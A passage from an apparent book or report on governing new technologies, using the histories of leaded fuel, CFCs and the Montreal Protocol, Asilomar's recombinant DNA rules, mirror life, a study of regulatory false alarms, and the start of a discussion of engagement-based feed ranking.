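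Much of the old lead is still in the soil near roads, where it will probably stay for centuries. Wind and traffic stir some of it back into the air. Chen and colleagues report that lead from gasoline still makes up about 30 to 40 percent of the lead in London's air, more than two decades after Britain stopped selling leaded fuel for ordinary cars. The release is irreversible in the sense that nobody can collect lead dust that has spread over a continent, but a city can cover a single playground with clean soil. Hurricane Katrina's floodwater spread low-lead sediment over much of New Orleans in 2005, and Mielke found that lead in the city's soil and in local children's blood fell afterward. The sediment may explain only part of the drop in children's blood lead, because levels were falling across the country anyway and many families had moved.

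Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Many of their engines need high-octane fuel to prevent knock, which is more dangerous in the air than on the road. In 2023 the EPA determined that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. But a 2024 US law requires airports that sold leaded aviation gasoline in 2022 to keep offering it through 2030, unless they first adopt an approved unleaded fuel that nearly all such aircraft can use.

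## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and filled insulating foam. They thinned the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere where ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone gave a good reason to fear them, whereas scientists warned about leaded gasoline before motorists could buy it. CFCs therefore fit Collingridge's account of early ignorance far better than lead does, yet governments got rid of them much faster.

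### A safer refrigerant

A refrigerator moves heat by letting a liquid evaporate inside the cabinet and compressing the vapour outside until it turns back into liquid. The liquid has to boil at a low temperature. In the 1920s, leaks of the usual liquids from household refrigerators killed people. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide are toxic, and methyl chloride is both toxic and flammable.

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on tetraethyl lead, looked for a better refrigerant for Frigidaire, General Motors' refrigerator company. His group made dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled the gas and exhaled it over a lit candle. The candle went out and Midgley was unharmed, which showed the audience that the gas did not burn and was not very poisonous. General Motors and DuPont set up a company to sell it as Freon.

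Other industries then found uses for the gas, which seemed harmless. In the 1940s American troops used it to propel insecticide from spray cans, and after the war it was used in cans of hairspray and deodorant. Manufacturers used the related CFC-11 to form the bubbles in plastic foam, and electronics factories later cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. By 1972 the world was making about 800,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 a year. American output of fluorocarbons had grown by 8.7 percent a year over the previous decade, a rate that doubles production about every eight years.

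### What Molina and Rowland worked out

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published an account of where all this gas ends up. CFCs hardly dissolve in rain, react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, and do not absorb the sunlight that reaches it. They therefore last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths, which breaks chlorine atoms off them. Each free chlorine atom can then take part in two reactions:

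Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming more ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Chlorine is a catalyst, a substance that drives a reaction without being used up. The cycle pauses when a chlorine atom takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can free the chlorine again. The cycle ends only when the chlorine drifts back down and rain washes it out.

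Molina and Rowland calculated that CFC molecules would last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. If production stayed at its 1972 rate, the amount in the air would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s. CFCs would then release as many chlorine atoms each year as the number of nitrogen oxide molecules that other scientists expected from a fleet of supersonic aircraft. Those scientists had estimated that the aircraft would destroy 6 percent of the ozone, and chlorine seemed to catalyze ozone destruction more efficiently than nitrogen oxide.

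Their figures also imply that the world would have had to cut emissions by 88 to 97 percent just to stop the amount in the atmosphere from growing. The atmosphere then held about five years' worth of production. If a molecule lasts 40 years, about one fortieth of that stock is removed each year, or an eighth of a year's production. If it lasts 150 years, the share falls to a thirtieth of a year's production. Part of the response time was also outside anyone's control. Molina and Rowland added that the gas takes time to rise, so any measurable damage would get worse for a while even after emissions fell.

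No test in 1930 would have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Chemists tested whether a refrigerant would poison people or catch fire, and CFC-12 did neither. The first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone appeared only that year, and it did not involve chlorine. Nobody could measure CFCs in ordinary air until James Lovelock, a British chemist, built a sensitive enough detector in the late 1950s. When Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air in the early 1970s, he thought it was harmless and useful for tracing winds. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they rarely react with other substances, which also allowed them to last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

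The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of how governments handled past hazards, cites ozone holes as an example of surprises that come from ignorance rather than uncertainty. In Collingridge's terms, the makers of CFCs in 1930 made their decisions under ignorance.

The discovery also depended on an earlier argument about supersonic airliners. According to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), Paul Crutzen and others had warned in the early 1970s that nitrogen compounds from human activity could destroy stratospheric ozone. Plans for the airliners had made the question urgent, so chemists were already studying catalytic ozone loss when Lovelock reported his measurements. Without those plans, the warning about CFCs might have come later. Crutzen later pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine,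 and that if industry had built its refrigerants around bromine, severe ozone loss might have come before anyone knew how to recognise it.

### Aerosols first, and then a pause

The United States and Sweden banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning and seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The European Community followed in 1979 with a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up because manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which are flammable but cheap, or sell deodorant in a stick. Many American consumers had stopped buying the sprays before the ban took effect.

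CFCs had no ready replacements in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, and governments left these uses largely unregulated. Growth in these uses offset the fall in aerosols, and by 1987 the world was making about as much CFC-11 and CFC-12 as in 1974. The aerosol bans had shown that CFC use could be controlled, but they had also removed the most visible product and, with it, much of the public's interest.

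Manufacturers argued that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Kehoe had made nearly the same promise for leaded gasoline fifty years earlier. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, and producers and users formed an American lobby group to oppose further regulation. The EPA shelved its proposal under the Reagan administration.

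By 1984, ozone over Antarctica had been falling for several years, but forecasts of global ozone loss had become less alarming, which seemed to favour the industry. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the world's ozone. As chemists measured the reactions more accurately, the academy reduced its estimate to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. A regulator who trusted the best available forecast would have become less worried with each revision.

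### The hole over Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged ozone. By 1984 the springtime ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an account by the British research funding agency UKRI. Jonathan Shanklin, who analysed the readings, at first thought the decline might be peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest". He, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner published the result in May 1985.

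The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi told a conference in 1984 about extremely low ozone readings at another Antarctic station in the spring of 1982, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a history on the website of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The importance of these readings became clear only after the Halley paper, because a single bad spring could have been a fluke. Halley had decades of normal springs to compare with the bad ones, a baseline that researchers on lead lacked.

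The Antarctic ozone hole was also unexpected. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had written that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles in the stratosphere. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into active forms, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. The 1974 warning was right that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, but the forecasts based on it did not predict where, in which season or how fast the worst damage would occur.

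### A treaty that could be tightened

In March 1985, two months before the Halley paper, twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation on ozone that required no cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required its richer members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989 and halve it by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements that firmly connected the hole to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing.

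Governments thus accepted binding cuts while the cause of the hole was still in dispute. But the French atmospheric scientist Gérard Mégie (2006) argues that stricter precautions at an earlier stage would have prevented or shortened the problem at a fairly modest extra cost. The aerosol bans support his argument, since the first large cut had been cheap. The cost of acting in 1978 is harder to judge for refrigeration and electronics, because nobody had yet put much effort into finding replacements.

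Halving production could not have solved the problem because, by the arithmetic above, the world would still have been adding CFCs to the air much faster than the air could lose them. The protocol succeeded because its members could correct it. They set up panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. The panels report at least every four years, and the members can then adjust the limits on substances the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every member without new ratification, even members that voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

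In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996, with small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Poorer countries had until 2010. Each time the technology panel reported that substitutes worked, stricter limits became easier to agree on, and those limits gave companies a reason to develop more substitutes. The limits were what Collingridge called corrigible, meaning easy to correct, which partly made up for CFC technology being much harder to correct.

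CFCs were easier to control because a small number of chemical companies made nearly all of the world's supply, with DuPont alone making about a quarter. Governments could measure the output of a few factories much more easily than they could inspect hundreds of millions of refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol limited production and trade but let owners keep using existing equipment until it wore out. This kept the control cost low, but it also left a great deal of gas in use.

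The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, after a few years, sell to them. Each new member therefore made staying out more costly for the rest, much as in Arthur's model of adoption. Once most large economies had joined, countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries had used few chlorofluorocarbons and objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. China and India joined the treaty only after its members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays to convert factories and retrain technicians. An executive committee runs the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to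 the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told three American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

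The company explained this as keeping its 1975 promise. Sceptics attribute it to profit. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, many firms made them, and margins were low. A ban would force customers to buy newer, more expensive chemicals that fewer firms knew how to make. A third explanation is that an environmental group's lawsuit was pushing the EPA to regulate American producers alone, and DuPont preferred a treaty that also bound its European rivals.

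The profit explanation has a weakness. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1981 and had no plant producing them on a large scale in 1986, so it was taking a risk on chemicals it could not yet sell. Many of the expected customers also found alternatives to these chemicals. Electronics firms, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them in ways that needed no cleaning.

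DuPont's changes of position probably had different causes. The threat of American rules explains its support for a treaty in 1986 better than new evidence does, because the cause of the ozone hole was still unknown. The scientists' report explains its reversal within three weeks in March 1988, whereas no commercial change does. A company with more to lose might have disputed the report, but the prospect of selling substitutes made it much easier for DuPont to accept the evidence. Ethyl, whose main product was the lead additive, had no comparable alternative.

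### What the phase-out achieved

In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. Estimates of the harm avoided depend on imagining a world with no treaty. In a 2009 simulation of such a world, NASA scientists assumed that production of these substances grew by 3 percent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. According to a UN estimate also from 2009, cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), action since 1987 had prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Governments would probably have done something as the damage spread, so these figures are based on an unlikely degree of inaction.

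CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol benefited the climate, although nobody had designed it to. The same presentation puts this benefit at the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades, worth about 2.15 trillion euros at 10 euros a tonne.

The atmosphere is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone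 Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

A single year reveals little about this trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and cites an estimate by the Maryland scientist Paul Newman that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. Anyone judging the treaty by one of these years alone would have been too optimistic in 2025 or thought it was failing in 2026.

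| Event | Date | Years since the 1974 warning |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's warning | June 1974 | 0 |
| First national bans, on most spray cans | 1978 | 4 |
| Report of the ozone hole | May 1985 | 11 |
| First international limit takes effect | July 1989 | 15 |
| Production for most uses ends in richer countries | January 1996 | More than 21 |
| Production for most uses ends in poorer countries | January 2010 | More than 35 |
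| Expected recovery over Antarctica | About 2066 | About 92 |

The first national bans on CFCs came 4 years after the warning and the near-complete phase-out about 36 years after it, compared with 51 and almost 99 years for lead. But the warning about CFCs came 44 years after Midgley's demonstration. Unlike the delay over lead, the delay over CFCs came largely before anyone could have given a warning, and most of the remaining delay will come from the chemistry of the atmosphere. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, written after European ministers had accepted a complete phase-out in 1989, Farman credited the prospect of an end to the problem to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

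### Old gas, illegal gas and exempt gas

Much of the CFC that factories made before the bans is still in use or in landfills. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) mentions building insulation as one source of continuing leaks. Engineers can recover the gas from refrigerators fairly easily, but to recover it from insulation foam they must first collect the foam from demolished buildings. The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 developing countries list these stocks and plan their disposal. The stocks are smaller and easier to reach than the lead in roadside soil, and the gas becomes irretrievable only when it escapes.

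In 2018 NOAA scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Leaks from old foam could not explain the rise. Investigators found Chinese foam makers using newly made CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that roughly half of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illegal factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about the level of a decade earlier.

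The affair shows how much the treaty depends on measurements that its members do not control. Air samples exposed a violation that national reports had not revealed, but only after about six years. The source was easier to find because there happened to be stations downwind of it, but large parts of the world have no stations. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed adding stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also heard that observed emissions of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that some chemical plants produce as waste, still do not match what countries report.

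A bigger gap is legal, because the protocol does not limit ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of feedstock production would escape. The actual share is typically 3.6 percent, and production is rising. Reimann and colleagues estimate that if this continues, ozone recovery over the middle latitudes could come about seven years later (range 6 to 11). The exemption was reasonable on the original assumption, and the protocol's members can change it, but an industry has since grown up around it.

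### One substitute after another

The first replacements for CFCs in cooling were hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs. They contain hydrogen, so reactions in the lower atmosphere destroy most of them before they reach the ozone layer. Some of their chlorine still reaches it, and the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1992 to phase them out too. Richer countries had to stop nearly all production by 2020, and poorer countries have until 2030. The next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons or HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but many of them warm the climate over a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

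Scientists already knew that HFCs warm the climate when companies adopted them. Governments accepted this slower harm to stop the more urgent one of ozone depletion, which was sensible because CFCs warm the climate even more. The mistake was to let HFC use grow. By 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and emissions were on course to almost triple between 2020 and 2050.

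In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the protocol. Under the amendment, countries must cut production and consumption by 80 to 85 percent, with deadlines between 2036 and 2047, depending on their group. The Ozone Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

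The members could use the same panels, fund and reporting rules for HFCs that they had built for CFCs, which made control easier than starting again with a new treaty. This entrenchment of institutions was useful, but mechanical cooling had also become entrenched. Each new gas went into much the same kind of machine, and demand for the machines kept growing. The Secretariat now argues that, besides changing the refrigerant, countries need fans, shade and buildings that stay cool with less equipment.

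Manufacturers are replacing HFCs in car air conditioners with gases called hydrofluoroolefins, which break down within days and therefore cause little warming. One of the most common turns into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain carries into lakes and groundwater, where it persists. Regulators have not yet agreed on how harmful the acid is.

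## Recombinant DNA research: rules set before any harm was known

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to make recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from pieces of different organisms. Biologists restricted their own experiments with it before anyone had come to harm or had a product to sell, whereas governments restricted leaded gasoline and CFCs after companies had sold them for decades. The episode tests Collingridge's premise that people know too little about a new technology to justify controlling it.

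### The pause and the conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment with an animal tumour virus. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, heard about it through one of Berg's students and called him to object, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg consulted other colleagues, decided he could not be certain that his staff were safe, and postponed the experiment.

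Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that many recombinant DNA researchers had trained as biochemists and were unfamiliar with the usual precautions for handling microbes, so colleagues with a background in microbiology had to point out the hazards.

In April 1974 Berg met with a small group of scientists, and on 26 July they published an open letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. It was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

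The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that research should resume under safeguards, although some prominent participants objected. The conference sorted experiments into four grades of estimated risk, from minimal to high, with stricter precautions for higher grades. It also asked researchers to postpone a few kinds of experiment for which no existing precautions seemed adequate. Wherever possible, researchers were to use weakened microbes that could not survive outside a laboratory, which would limit the harm from an accident even if nobody noticed it.

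The organisers admitted that the grades were partly guesswork. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called them "interim assignments", which later experience might raise or lower. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start because they knew so little: "It is this ignorance that has compelled us".

Collingridge thought that people who didn't yet know a technology's harms had no grounds for controlling it, but the scientists at Asilomar treated their ignorance as a reason to restrict research. The two views can be reconciled, because ignorance is a poor reason for a burdensome and permanent restriction but can be a good reason for a light and temporary one while researchers find out more, provided someone can lift it later.

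The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the conference's principles into detailed guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976, less than two years after the open letter. National limits on CFCs took longer to follow the first warning, and those on leaded gasoline took far longer. In January 1979 the NIH eased the rules for experiments with the most widely used laboratory bacterium, because none had caused any harm. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were free of regulation, and pupils at good high schools were doing some of them, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

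### Why early control worked

In 1975 nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA. A pause delayed researchers and perhaps lost them credit for a discovery, but no company lost sales. No one was in the position of the Ethyl Corporation, whose main product was what critics wanted to stop. Useful products began to appear in growing numbers only in the mid-1980s, and a pause then would have met much stronger resistance.

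The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. Biologists were also used to having panels of colleagues judge their proposals, so the new committee overseeing the guidelines looked familiar. Few private laboratories used the technique, and the US National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies made those few comply. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the same guidelines.

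The rules came quickly, but the political dispute over the research was heated. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings and set up its own committee to inspect university laboratories. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to block the research until the NIH had studied its environmental impact. Between 1976 and 1979 members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the work, but disagreed too much to pass any. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, estimated that the dispute took up between a third and half of his working time from 1976 to 1978.

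Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines instead of legally binding regulations, partly because the NIH could revise guidelines more easily. If Congress had passed a strict law, loosening it would probably have required another law. The bills' failure therefore helped keep the controls reversible. It also left the decision with unelected scientists and officials, the same drawback Parson acknowledges in his own proposal for adjustable rules.

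Other rules proved harder to loosen. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that US agencies still judged crops made with recombinant DNA more strictly than conventionally bred crops, whose genetic changes may be unknown. They blamed the early debate, which had focused on the novelty of the technique and led agencies to write special criteria for its products. If they are right, the precautions had themselves become entrenched. But Berg and Singer both helped organise Asilomar and strongly supported the technology, and not everyone shares their confidence in the crops.

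### Objections to the Asilomar model

The Asilomar conference avoided Collingridge's dilemma for accidents but not for the technology's social effects, because it left out the ethical and legal questions that genetic engineering raised. Berg and Singer wrote that the organisers left these out deliberately, because they had little time and the applications were still speculative. This is a fair defence of a four-day meeting about laboratory safety, but by 1995 the questions had become pressing. Employers and insurers might discriminate against people with particular genes, and religious leaders from 80 faiths were opposing patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals. By then an industry existed, and Berg and Singer argued that it might not invest without patents.

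Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected to letting the NIH regulate research that it also funded. Peterson describes a wider split among politically active scientists. Radicals wanted the public to have much more say over which research went ahead, while reformers thought scientists should take the lead because they understood the risks. In 1978 the US secretary of health added lay members to the NIH's committee. Fredrickson feared they would not follow the science, but later decided they had helped calm the dispute.

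Chargaff's objection had some merit, because the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments. But they had also raised the alarm themselves, although this hindered their own work somewhat. The NIH's committee met in public and published its transcripts, and many competing laboratories could check each other's results. Research on leaded gasoline lacked these safeguards during the decades when the industry paid for nearly all of it.

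Another objection is that the scientists were lucky. Parson suggests in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that when knowledge is this weak, a risk assessment may be little more than a ceremony, and the decision to proceed remains a gamble. Berg and Singer reply, in effect, that researchers had done millions of experiments without incident. That record is good evidence against a common danger but weaker evidence against a rare catastrophe. If each experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a million experiments would still produce none more than a third of the time.

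Biologists later found that different species exchange genes in nature. This is a better reason for confidence, because it means the experiments were less novel than people had feared. Nobody could rely on this finding in 1975, so the decision to resume may have been a gamble even if the danger was never real.

If the danger was negligible, however, the pause and the guidelines prevented little or no harm, and the case was probably a false alarm. It shows that a society can control a technology early and relax the controls later, but not that doing so saved anyone. The burden on research seems to have been modest. Some experiments were paused for about seven months, and a few years of strict precautions followed. Products arrived later than scientists had predicted, but Berg and Singer attribute this to the difficulty of the work. Berg also came to think that the early caution had helped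 the field succeed.

### Mirror life

Some scientists are now trying to stop mirror life before it exists. It would be a microbe whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. In December 2024 a group of researchers warned that such an organism might be extremely dangerous and called for international guidelines against creating one. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota stopped her own research on mirror cells, according to ZME Science. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

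The campaign against mirror life asks for more than Berg's 1974 letter, which called for a pause until a conference could meet. In 2025, participants at a conference named after Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developers, as Yandell Henderson wanted for leaded gasoline.

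The stricter demand makes sense because a microbe that reproduces and spreads might be impossible to recall. But the NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines because researchers had done the experiments and nothing had gone wrong. A ban on creating mirror organisms would prevent researchers from collecting that kind of evidence, so any argument for lifting it would have to rest on indirect research.

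Official responses have varied. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, while the British funding agency UKRI only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government regulation.

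In 2026 the White House barred federal funding for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. No government had passed a law against the research by September, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The American policy moves the review of risky projects from the funding agencies to an independent committee, which partly meets Chargaff's objection. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and their eligibility for new life-science grants for five years. Congress would have to act to restrict privately funded work.

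The policy's wording has worried even some supporters of tighter controls on dangerous research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted such controls, said it could turn out to be too loose or too strict. A good rule on mirror life would have to define it in a way that prevents the organism without stopping work on mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce, which the United Nations University notes may be useful in medicine.

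The conditions that helped in 1974 may also weaken with time. A voluntary agreement is much easier to keep among a few laboratories that know one another. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and allow more people to attempt it.

### How often early alarms are wrong

Critics of precautionary regulation often say that most early suspicions of harm turn out to be mistaken. If so, requiring developers to prove that a technology is harmless would be expensive. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) investigated the claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts.

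A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national reviews, and then at scientific journal articles. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists their verdict on every case.

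| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

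Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The programme cost over $100 million, and a rare nerve disease was more common among people who had received the vaccine.

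The other two did involve restrictions. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did not do so in people. The Food and Drug Administration was also slow to approve irradiating food to kill germs, although reviews found that irradiated food was safe to eat.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praised the idea of counting false alarms but argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. They had also taken the assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin's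 feared risks were real. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false alarms.

If Cox is right, some of the 28 "real" risks belong among the unsettled cases. That would make the study less conclusive, but it would not show that false alarms are common. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they remain confident that few would qualify as false alarms.

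The study is good evidence that people who complain of overregulation are often wrong. The warnings they called false alarms included those about the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But four out of 88 is not the error rate of early warnings, because the researchers started with complaints, most of them from a small number of publications, rather than with a representative set of warnings or regulations.

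Even within the list, the rate of false alarms depends on how one treats the unsettled cases. The four false alarms are less than 5 percent of all 88 cases, but one in eight of the 32 that the researchers classed as either real risks or false alarms. If regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and none of the risks had proved real, the total would rise to 36, or 41 percent of the list. Some cases may stay unsettled indefinitely, because it is very hard to prove that something never causes harm. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

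Recombinant DNA research is missing from the list, although it might well have qualified. The NIH restricted it because of a suspected danger that most experts now think was negligible, though the NIH's guidelines were arguably not quite regulations. A search for complaints tends to miss restrictions that officials relaxed before many people had reason to complain.

The count also leaves out the benefits people lost. Fifteen years passed between the withdrawal of permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and the approval of irradiated spices in 1983, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch false alarms quickly. They cite an estimate that irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year, and note that nobody has a complete estimate of the costs and benefits.

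Restrictions on real risks can also do serious harm. One critic argued that the United States became more dependent on fossil fuels because it stopped building nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident. Hansen and Tickner do not consider nuclear power a false alarm, because accidents and radioactive waste are real concerns and high costs also discouraged construction. Yet Parson's comparison of deaths from nuclear and coal power suggests that avoiding a real danger may have exposed people to a greater one. A count of false alarms omits such harm, as well as the loss of any products that were never developed because of restrictions.

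## Ranking of posts on social media

Facebook began using software to rank its users' posts in the late 2000s, with no rules like those biologists had placed on recombinant DNA research before anyone had a product to sell. Within about ten years, the software determined which posts well over a billion people saw each day. By Collingridge's criteria it should have been easy to correct, because a single company runs it on its own computers and can change it for every user within days. Facebook has changed it many times, but its managers resisted changes that made people use the site less.

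### How a feed scores a post

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. When someone opens the app, the software gathers the posts that person could see. A statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of each action on each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the post with the highest total at the top.

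The weights below come from Facebook's 2018 system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using leaked documents. The two posts and their probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Friend's photo: chance | Friend's photo: points | Political attack: chance | Political attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
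| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
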